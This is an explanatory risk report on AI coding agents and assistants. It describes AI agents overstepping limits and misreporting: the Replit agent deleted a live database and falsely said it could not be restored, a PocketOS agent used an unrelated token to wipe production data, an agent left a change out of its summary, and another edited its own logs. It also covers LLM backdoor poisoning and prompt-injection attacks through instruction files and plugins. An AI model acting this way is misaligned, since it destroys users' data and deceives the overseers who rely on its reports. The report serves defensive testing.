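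### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to create a backdoor in a model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents reliably created a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. The larger models trained on much more text, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,500 documents to poison the largest model.

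This backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The result is not evidence that 250 documents would be enough to make a model steal data or write malicious code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and many current models are far larger. But the result undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting a few bad pages.

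Clean training data can even help an attacker plant a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model fine-tuned only on the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers, never did this. When the researchers added clean lists to the same poisoned ones, the backdoor appeared, and it grew stronger as they added more clean lists. When they kept the total number of examples fixed, the effect was strongest with a mixture and almost vanished when the examples were all clean or all poisoned.

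Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In simplified form, the model predicts the behaviour as a × (the task is a list) + b × (the trigger is present). If all the training examples are poisoned, they all have both features, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit, and the model may link the behaviour to the task. Clean lists have neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so adding them forces a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1. The trigger will then produce the behaviour on other tasks too. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor but didn't fully remove it.

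This matters if the retailer fine-tunes a model on its own code and bug reports, since some bug reports quote customers. A firm that suspects a batch of examples should train one small model on that batch and another on the full mixture, because training on the batch alone may not reveal a problem. Even then, the tester has to guess the trigger. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, so passing thousands of ordinary tests is almost no evidence that the model has no trigger. The retailer can't inspect the training data of a model it rents, so its main protection is to limit what the agent can do and check the code it writes.

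### Instruction files and repositories

A repository contains a project's files and their history. Many repositories include files with instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or name things. Agents are supposed to follow these files, which makes the files an unusually good place for an attacker to insert malicious instructions.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often a poisoned instruction file could make an agent run an attacker's commands. Their testing program, AIShellJack, contains 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real intruders' methods. They inserted each attack into coding rules like those developers share online, and described the harmful action as routine technical work. The program then opened a real project, prompted the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and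 logged the commands the agent ran.

The tests used 2025 versions of two code editors, Cursor and Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot. When Cursor selected the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The table compares the editors and models on one project.

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
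| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor but better in Copilot, so a firm can't assume that a model's rate in one product will hold in another.

These rates describe editors that ran every command without asking for approval. Some firms work this way, but a developer who read each command before approving it would stop some of the attacks. The program also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the attack was incomplete. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the attacks it had counted as successful had run to completion. If that share applies to Cursor's worst result, about 75% of the attacks did everything the attacker wanted. However, each attack got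 only one attempt and couldn't adapt, so a persistent attacker might do better.

Both editors have changed since then. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that had let planted text make Copilot edit its settings to turn off its own approval prompts. Some newer models also resist injection far better, as Anthropic's 2026 coding tests with adaptive attackers showed, but progress is uneven. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an August 2026 study by Yang et al. of 2,826 malicious skill files (skill files are reusable guides that teach an agent a particular job). About 96% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code.

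Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and concluded that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more than 85% of the time. That figure comes largely from work by Nasr and colleagues on broken defences, and the review's table covers only six programs that scan text for injected instructions. The programs' reported failure rates were all below 12%, but adaptive attackers raised them to between 78% and 93%. These results are a strong argument against relying on such a scanner, but they don't measure how often attackers take over a coding agent.

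The review also misreports AIShellJack's results. It gives success rates of 84% for stealing data and 41% for gaining lasting access, but Liu and colleagues found 55.6% and 62.7%. The 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest results across editors, models and projects. The review's count of attack techniques is also inconsistent, with 42 in the summary and 31 in the introduction. The review is more useful as a list of attack routes than as a source of rates.

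An attacker appears to have tried a planted instruction file outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, said it had found such a file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a long document that looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end told the agent to install a package from a known malware campaign. Forever blocked the installation before any code ran. It couldn't determine how the file got there, but it showed that a web page can save one to Downloads, which some browsers allow without asking the user.

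The attack also needs someone to start an agent in that folder. Forever says about half of its customers have done so, perhaps to tidy up their files, but nobody has independently checked that figure. In the company's own tests, the planted file worked on OpenAI's Codex more than 90% of the time. It also changed Codex's settings for the whole machine, so later sessions in other folders would load the attacker's addition. Forever tested Claude Code with a different file that aimed to leak a login token, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Because the tests differed, comparing the two rates doesn't show which product is safer, although Forever did say that Claude was harder to fool.

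Ignoring unfamiliar instruction files would stop this attack but not others. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that used text scattered through a library's source code. Claude Code and Codex, using 2026 models, ran the attacker's code while checking the library for security flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes an attack made through a single public bug report. The security firm Novee found critical flaws of this kind in coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running on their own repositories with default settings.

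Scanning a repository may not reveal an attack. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team in which the repository looked clean, but routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch malicious code stored elsewhere and run it. The code gave the attacker control of the developer's machine.

### Packages and plugins

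A package runs code on the developer's machine, often as soon as the agent installs it. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) shows how readily this happens inside companies. Researchers distributed code with a harmless beacon that reported each installation and which program had started it, and they traced installations to agents including Claude and Codex. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, blamed agents for treating vendors' documentation as "ground truth", and the people supervising them for not questioning it either.

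A malicious package can manipulate an AI coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a new instruction file. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. The delay was a harmless substitute for code that could do damage. Because the summary omitted the change, the developer would have had to read the code itself to find it.

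Plugins give the agent new instructions, commands and connections to other services. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugins run with all of the user's permissions and outside any sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can do). A plugin may call a script that calls another service, even though the user agreed only to the original installation.

Firms can guard against unwanted changes to a plugin by pinning it, which means recording the identifier of the exact version they have approved. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this protection. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install different code while the pin appeared to be working. The agents requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository, including someone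 who had stolen its owner's account, could exploit this without the developer clicking on anything.

The marketplace that listed the plugin couldn't fix the flaw, so customers depended on the agents' makers. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 in June and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. AIR had reported no fix for Copilot, and Google decided not to patch Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users. Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the fix, so a firm that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

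### The tool itself

An attacker who alters an agent's own software doesn't need to wait for the agent to find a poisoned file. In July 2025, a hacker altered Amazon's Q extension in this way, but he added only a prompt, so the attack also depended on the model following it.

The attack on Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 relied on stolen credentials, not on a model's behaviour. The marketplace offers extensions for Cursor's editor, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. These let the attacker into some of Cursor's internal tools, where further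 stolen credentials eventually gave access to the marketplace's stored copies of extensions.

On 29 October, the attacker replaced copies of the Claude Code extension with malicious ones. The marketplace served them for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites an Anthropic employee as saying that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were unaffected.

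Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the extension collected details about the computer and tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in. On most machines the login would have failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. But it still installed the attacker's login key and background programs that kept trying to connect, so uninstalling the extension might not be enough. The notice named only version 2.1.313. Cursor later added 2.1.312, so a firm that searched its machines only on the day of the notice could have missed affected machines.

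The retailer could keep its own store of approved extensions and hold each new copy for five days before developers can install it. That would have kept out both the Cursor copy and the altered Amazon extension, which was public for two days, as long as someone learned of the attacks and deleted the held copies. The hold would also delay security fixes, including the ones for Plugin4Shell, so the retailer would need a way to release urgent updates early.

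### Manipulated models and replaced software

| Case | What the attacker changed or could change | Did it depend on the model following text? | What a firm should test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted file in Downloads | A text file | Yes | How often the agent follows planted instructions |
| Plugin4Shell | A plugin's code | No | Whether the installed files match the approved version |
| Amazon Q extension | A prompt inside the extension | Yes | Both of the above |
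| Cursor's marketplace | An extension's code | No | Whether the installed files match the publisher's, and whether new login keys or startup programs appear |

Tests with planted instructions measure how often a system follows them, and a firm can reduce that rate by choosing a more robust model or adding safeguards. Comparing files shows whether each machine has a mismatch, and a single mismatch is reason enough to investigate. Even the most injection-resistant model available would not have protected a developer with the backdoored Claude Code extension.

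### Testing the retailer's coding agent

The retailer should test on a machine it can restore to its original state after each run. The machine should hold decoy keys but no real credentials, and should be able to reach only servers the tester controls. Liu and colleagues used a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and saved the altered code along with every command. The retailer should also record each file the agent reads or writes, each package it installs and each connection it attempts. It should keep this record on a separate machine the agent can't reach, because the agent in AISI's incident edited its earlier activity to hide what it had done.

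The tester then copies the retailer's repositories and plants marked text in five places: an instruction file, the project's introductory page, a code comment, a bug report and a package's documentation. Each text asks for an action that no developer would want, such as sending a decoy key to the test server. A request to create an empty file would be a poor test, because an agent is supposed to follow such requests in an instruction file. The tester uses a different decoy key in each place to see which text the agent followed.

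With 12 ordinary tasks and five repetitions of each, the five places require 300 runs. The agent should have the same approval settings that developers really use, and the tester should include some clean repositories to check that it still does useful work. Suppose that two of the places give these results:

| Place | Runs | Runs in which the agent read the text | Runs in which it sent the key | Share of all runs | Share of runs in which it read the text |
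| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file | 60 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| Bug report | 60 | 12 | 3 | 5% | 25% |

The overall rates are equal, but the agent rarely opened the bug report. Developers who regularly ask it to fix reported bugs would face a rate closer to the 25%, although 12 runs are too few to measure it precisely. A run in which the agent never read the planted text doesn't test whether it would have resisted, but without the log of what it read, the tester would count that run as a success.

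Before restoring the machine, the tester should start a second session in a clean folder and see whether anything from the first one carries over. This check would have caught Forever's planted file, which changed Codex's settings for every folder. The tester should also compare the agent's settings and instruction files before and after each run, even if the agent didn't send the key.

A separate exercise should test whether the agent installs software that was changed after approval. The tester approves and pins a harmless plugin in a private test marketplace, changes the code behind it, and compares what the agent installs with the approved files. In a second exercise, the tester installs a dummy extension that adds a login key and a startup program to the test machine, without telling the security team. The retailer should time how long it takes anyone to notice, and repeat both exercises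 whenever it updates the agent or changes where its extensions come from.

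## Measuring how reliable the system's work is

An AI system that resists every attacker can still do bad work. The retailer can sort these failures by what the user receives. The assistant may tell a customer something false or cite a source that doesn't exist. An agent may report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, or take harmful actions that nobody requested. Flawed generated code is also unreliable work, but finding the flaws requires security tests.

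### A false refund policy

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

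In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's information. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another, so the chatbot's link to the correct policy didn't help the airline. Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way.

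The sum is trivial for an airline, but an assistant can repeat a false statement whenever the subject comes up. If a single fault makes the retailer's assistant misstate the returns policy to 500 customers, the firm could face up to 500 refund disputes.

### Invented sources

In July 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors, and a journalist asked the government about them. DEWR, the department that had commissioned the report, called the allegations serious and demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day.

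Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 (roughly 22%) of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review still stood. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Those processes might have caught the errors.

Lawyers and people representing themselves have made the same mistake in court. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, listed 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that in American cases where a lawyer had to pay a penalty or costs, the median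 amount was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure will rise as the quarter continues and he finds more decisions. However, Vaquill counted 361 American cases involving lawyers between January and early October 2026, up from 207 in all of 2025.

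None of these figures is an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many invented cases no judge noticed. To measure an error rate, a firm needs a test with a known number of questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test, published in 2025 by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are older than the ones lawyers use now, but the result is a reason not to assume that retrieval prevents hallucinations.

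A real source can also fail to support the claim. Hicks describes a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists, but only a careful reader can tell whether the case supports the lawyer's point. A lawyer also has to find out whether a later court has overturned the decision. The retailer's assistant could make similar mistakes by quoting a real returns policy that doesn't cover sale items, or one that the firm replaced last year. A tester who checks only that the cited document exists will miss both mistakes.

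### False reports and deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that nothing in the live system should change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one anyway and recovered it. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* lists other false reports from the agent, including made-up test results. The false report about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

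Replit responded by separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones. This separation isn't enough if the agent can find a credential for the live system. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor's code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups appeared to be gone.

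PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those commands. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the product didn't make the right choice obvious. Either a narrower token or the delay would have prevented most of the harm, even if the agent were no more reliable.

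When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. He treats this as a confession, but as with Mythos 5's justifications, the record of commands is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, and its count doesn't show how many agents worked without trouble.

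### Bad advice at Meta

An agent can also cause damage by leading someone else to take the harmful step. In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and the incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the faulty advice and so made sensitive company and user data accessible to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

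The data stayed accessible for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. It confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. According to a Meta employee cited in Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), other security issues contributed to the severity, so the bad advice may have been only one of several causes.

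Accounts differ on what the agent did. In *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, Knowles (2026) describes an engineer who asked the agent a routine question and followed its answer, and mentions no unauthorised post. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, says that the agent gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval", which could suggest that it changed the access settings itself. The Information's version deserves the most weight because its reporter saw the internal documents. In that version, the agent's only unauthorised action was to publish an answer, and a person made the change that exposed the data.

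A firm could have removed the agent's access to every sensitive system and still had the same incident. The safety executive Nik Kairinos is quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* as saying that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". The post was even labelled as AI-generated. When the retailer tests its coding agent, it should therefore grade the agent's advice by what would happen if a developer followed it.

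### Knowing and guessing

A model that lacks the answer to a question can either decline to answer or guess. A firm can't infer a model's readiness to guess from its knowledge, or vice versa. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, measures both with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. At the test's launch in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus got the best combined score because it guessed less.

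If a is the accuracy and g is the guessing rate, the share of all questions that get a false answer is (1 − a) × g. The table compares two models that both have 60% accuracy.

| | Guesses on 59% of the rest | Guesses on 4% of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| False answers | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| Questions declined | 16.4% | 38.4% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 28.2% | 2.6% |

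The first model would give a false answer to almost one question in four, although a ranking by accuracy would show a tie.

Both guessing rates come from real models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Google's two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates in its current results, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. A model with that accuracy would still give false answers to 12.4% of questions if it guessed on 59% of the remaining 21%.

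A low guessing rate can also mislead. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining most questions, but it wouldn't be much use to the retailer's customers. Larger cuts in guessing are possible without losing accuracy, as OpenAI showed by lowering the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

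How much guessing a firm should accept depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a false one is worth −c, and declining is worth 0. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). Artificial Analysis's combined score sets c at 1, so a guess raises the score on average if it's more likely right than wrong. If a false statement about refunds does the retailer nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise pass the question to staff.

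The retailer can't use the published rates to predict the assistant's error rate, because models answer the benchmark's questions from memory, while the assistant can read the retailer's policies. The retailer needs its own test, including some questions that its documents don't answer, so that it can count any definite answer to those as a guess.

### Honesty about completed work

Some system cards include tests of whether a model reports that it couldn't do a task. The usual method is to remove something the model needs and check its response. For its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI asked models about images that it had removed from the prompt. Its older model o3 gave confident answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a related test, Anthropic gave models programming tasks in which no honest solution could pass the checks, and counted how often they wrote code that passed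 without solving the task.

Rates from such tests are much higher than a user would normally encounter, because the tester has made the task impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in conversations that resembled real use. It flagged deception, such as claiming to have done something the model had not done, in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current products.

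The retailer can run a similar test by disconnecting the refund tool on a copy of its assistant and sending 200 valid refund requests. Every reply that tells the customer the money is on its way is a false report. The tester should also make the tool return an error halfway through some of the requests, since a model that handles obvious failures well may still overlook partial ones. In both cases, the tester can check the payment log to see which refunds were issued.

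### Drawing and grading a sample

Planted failures show how the system behaves when something goes wrong. To find out how often the system's ordinary work is wrong, the retailer has to check a sample of it. Suppose the retailer's developers have the coding agent write 1,000 technical reports a month. The tester draws 400 at random from the 3,000 written since the provider last updated the model. Asking developers to suggest reports would bias the sample, because they remember the very bad and very good ones.

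Before anyone reads the reports, the firm should write down what counts as a material error. It might define one as any false statement that could lead a reader to make a wrong decision, spend money or expose data. A misspelt name usually wouldn't count, but a false claim that the tests had passed would. If the firm waits until it has seen the errors, it will be tempted to excuse the common ones.

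The graders shouldn't know who wrote each report, so that they don't judge the agent more strictly or leniently than a person. The tester can mix in reports that developers wrote and remove anything that identifies the author. The developers' reports also give the firm a human error rate to compare with the agent's. The graders need the underlying records as well as the text, since a well-written report can falsely claim that work was finished.

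Graders miss errors too, and using two graders helps estimate how many. Suppose each finds material errors in 12 of the agent's reports, and nine of those reports are the same. Together they have found 15. The second grader caught nine of the first one's 12, or 75%, so if the two work independently, the second grader's 12 are probably about 75% of all the reports with material errors, for a total of 16. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher.

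Sixteen errors in 400 reports is a rate of 4%. The simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 2.1% to 5.9%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable when errors are few, gives 2.5% to 6.4%. Four errors in 100 reports would also be 4%, but the Wilson interval would be 1.6% to 9.8%, too wide to tell a good system from a poor one. Even the interval for 400 reports is slightly too narrow, because the graders only estimated the sixteenth error.

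Random sampling works badly for rare disasters. If the agent carries out 20,000 tasks a month and the tester checks 400 of them and finds no destructive action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%, or 150 destructive actions a month, which no firm could accept. The retailer would learn more by recreating the situation at PocketOS, with a broken credential and a powerful token left in a nearby file. Whatever the result, it should limit the damage through permissions and tested backups.

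### What human review removes

Suppose a person reviews each month's 1,000 reports before anyone relies on them. If 4% contain material errors, 40 reports are faulty. A reviewer who catches 70% of them finds 28, and the other 12 reach their readers. The number of faulty reports that reach readers is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of reports, e is the share with material errors and c is the share of faulty reports the reviewer catches. Given the Wilson interval for e, that number could be from about 7 to 19.

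The calculation assumes that someone reviews every report. If busy staff approve a fifth of them unread, the share of faulty reports caught falls from 70% to 56%, and about 18 get through. Deloitte's admission suggests that skipped reviews are a realistic problem even at a firm that sells quality assurance.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the system improves and its errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a test where half of the cases had cancer, but 30% when the researchers added the cases to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

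In 2003, however, David Gur and colleagues varied the frequency of abnormalities in chest X-rays between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. They measured how well readers separated suspicious images from normal ones, and readers can keep that ability while becoming more reluctant to report a problem. Because reluctant readers miss more, that would reconcile this result with studies that found more misses.

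Trust in the AI may matter as well as rarity. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI advice. Those given a better AI made less accurate assessments than those given a worse one, and appeared to put in less effort. None of these experiments involved long technical reports, where checking a claim takes far more work than glancing at an X-ray, so the percentages may not apply to such reports. But an effect in the same direction is plausible enough that the retailer shouldn't assume its 70% will last.

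A better model can still reduce the number of faulty reports that get through, even if reviewers become less careful. If a new model cuts the errors from 40 a month to 10, fewer faulty reports get through than before even if the reviewers catch nothing. If it cuts them only to 20, more get through than before once the reviewers catch fewer than 40% of them.

The retailer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to a few reports each month and counting how many they find. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scans. The planted errors should resemble the ones the system makes, including citing a real source that doesn't support the claim and falsely stating that a test has passed. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep the reviewers more alert. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove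 any that the reviewers miss before the reports go out.

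## Estimating the cost of a security failure

The retailer's tests measure how often an attack on its assistant succeeds. To calculate the expected loss, the retailer also has to estimate how many attacks will occur and how much a successful one would cost, which testing the assistant can't reveal. Security specialists have produced several lists and scores for AI risks that help a firm find and rank its risks, but they don't give probabilities or sums of money.

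### Lists and scores

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of ten main risks for applications built on language models. Hundreds of specialists worked on the list, according to OWASP (2026). Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires (SC Media, 2026). The list also covers poisoned data, weaknesses in suppliers' components and misinformation.

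The order of OWASP's list is partly a matter of opinion. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that firms work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or victims rarely noticed it. Misinformation is seventh on the list but among the most common risks by incident count, perhaps because any user can spot a false answer and complain about it.

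The retailer can check its three-column list against two other catalogues to see whether it has overlooked a type of failure. MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, which a tester can also use to find attacks to try. NIST's generative AI profile, published in 2024, describes 12 risks and suggests actions for each, though some of the risks, such as environmental harm, have little to do with security.

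Scores try to measure how serious a flaw is. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of a single flaw from 0 to 10, based on questions such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much the flaw exposes. OWASP has drafted a scheme for AI agents, AIVSS, that starts from the CVSS score and raises it if the agent has features that could make an attack worse:

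uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on how developed the attack is, from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one already in use. M is 1 for a system with weak safeguards and 0.67 for one with strong safeguards.

Suppose the assistant's weakness to injection has a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant issues refunds without approval and takes its instructions in ordinary language, so it scores 1 on both factors. If it scores 0.5 on five others and 0 on the last three, the total, F, is 4.5. T is 0.97 for an attack that someone has demonstrated, so the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.7. The final score is 7.7, which OWASP classes as high. Strong safeguards would lower it to 5.2, or medium.

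When a flaw scores much higher on AIVSS than on CVSS, such as 7.1 against 2.1, OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw, since most of the danger comes from what the agent can do. But OWASP warns that the gap between two scores doesn't correspond to a difference in financial loss, and that firms shouldn't average scores. The scores also don't account for how often attacks happen, so the assistant would score 7.7 whether attackers attacked it once a year or every day.

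### Frequency times loss size

A firm can estimate its losses in money using FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). The central quantity is the expected annual loss, which is the number of loss events expected in a year multiplied by their average cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) treats a version of this formula as introductory material. The number of events and their average cost are harder to find.

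FAIR breaks each half of the formula into parts that are easier to estimate. The frequency of loss depends on how often attackers try and how often an attempt leads to a loss. The size of the loss includes the firm's direct costs, such as investigation and repairs, and costs from other people's reactions, such as fines and lawsuits. The analyst estimates each part as a range, which is wider when the firm knows less.

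The following inputs for the retailer's assistant are all assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Attack campaigns against the assistant | 20 a year |
| Campaigns that take control of the assistant | 2% |
| Successful campaigns that reach customer records | 25% |
| Average cost when an attacker reaches the records | $600,000 |

A campaign covers everything one attacker tries before succeeding or giving up, so the 2% should come from tests that allow many attempts. The expected number of loss events is 20 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. At $600,000 each, the expected annual loss is $60,000.

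The retailer would lose nothing in most years and might lose $600,000 in a bad one, so it is unlikely to lose $60,000 in any given year. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ at 0.1, the chance is 9.5% in one year and 39% over five.

Attackers reuse methods that work, so the thefts may not be independent. If every working attack led to five thefts before anyone stopped it, the same average of 0.1 thefts a year would mean five thefts in about one year out of 50. The expected annual loss would still be $60,000, but a year with five thefts would cost $3 million, which the retailer might not survive.

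The formula also lets the retailer compare safeguards.

| Change | Events a year | Cost per event | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Halve the attack success rate | 0.05 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Limit each session to one customer's record | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Make both changes | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

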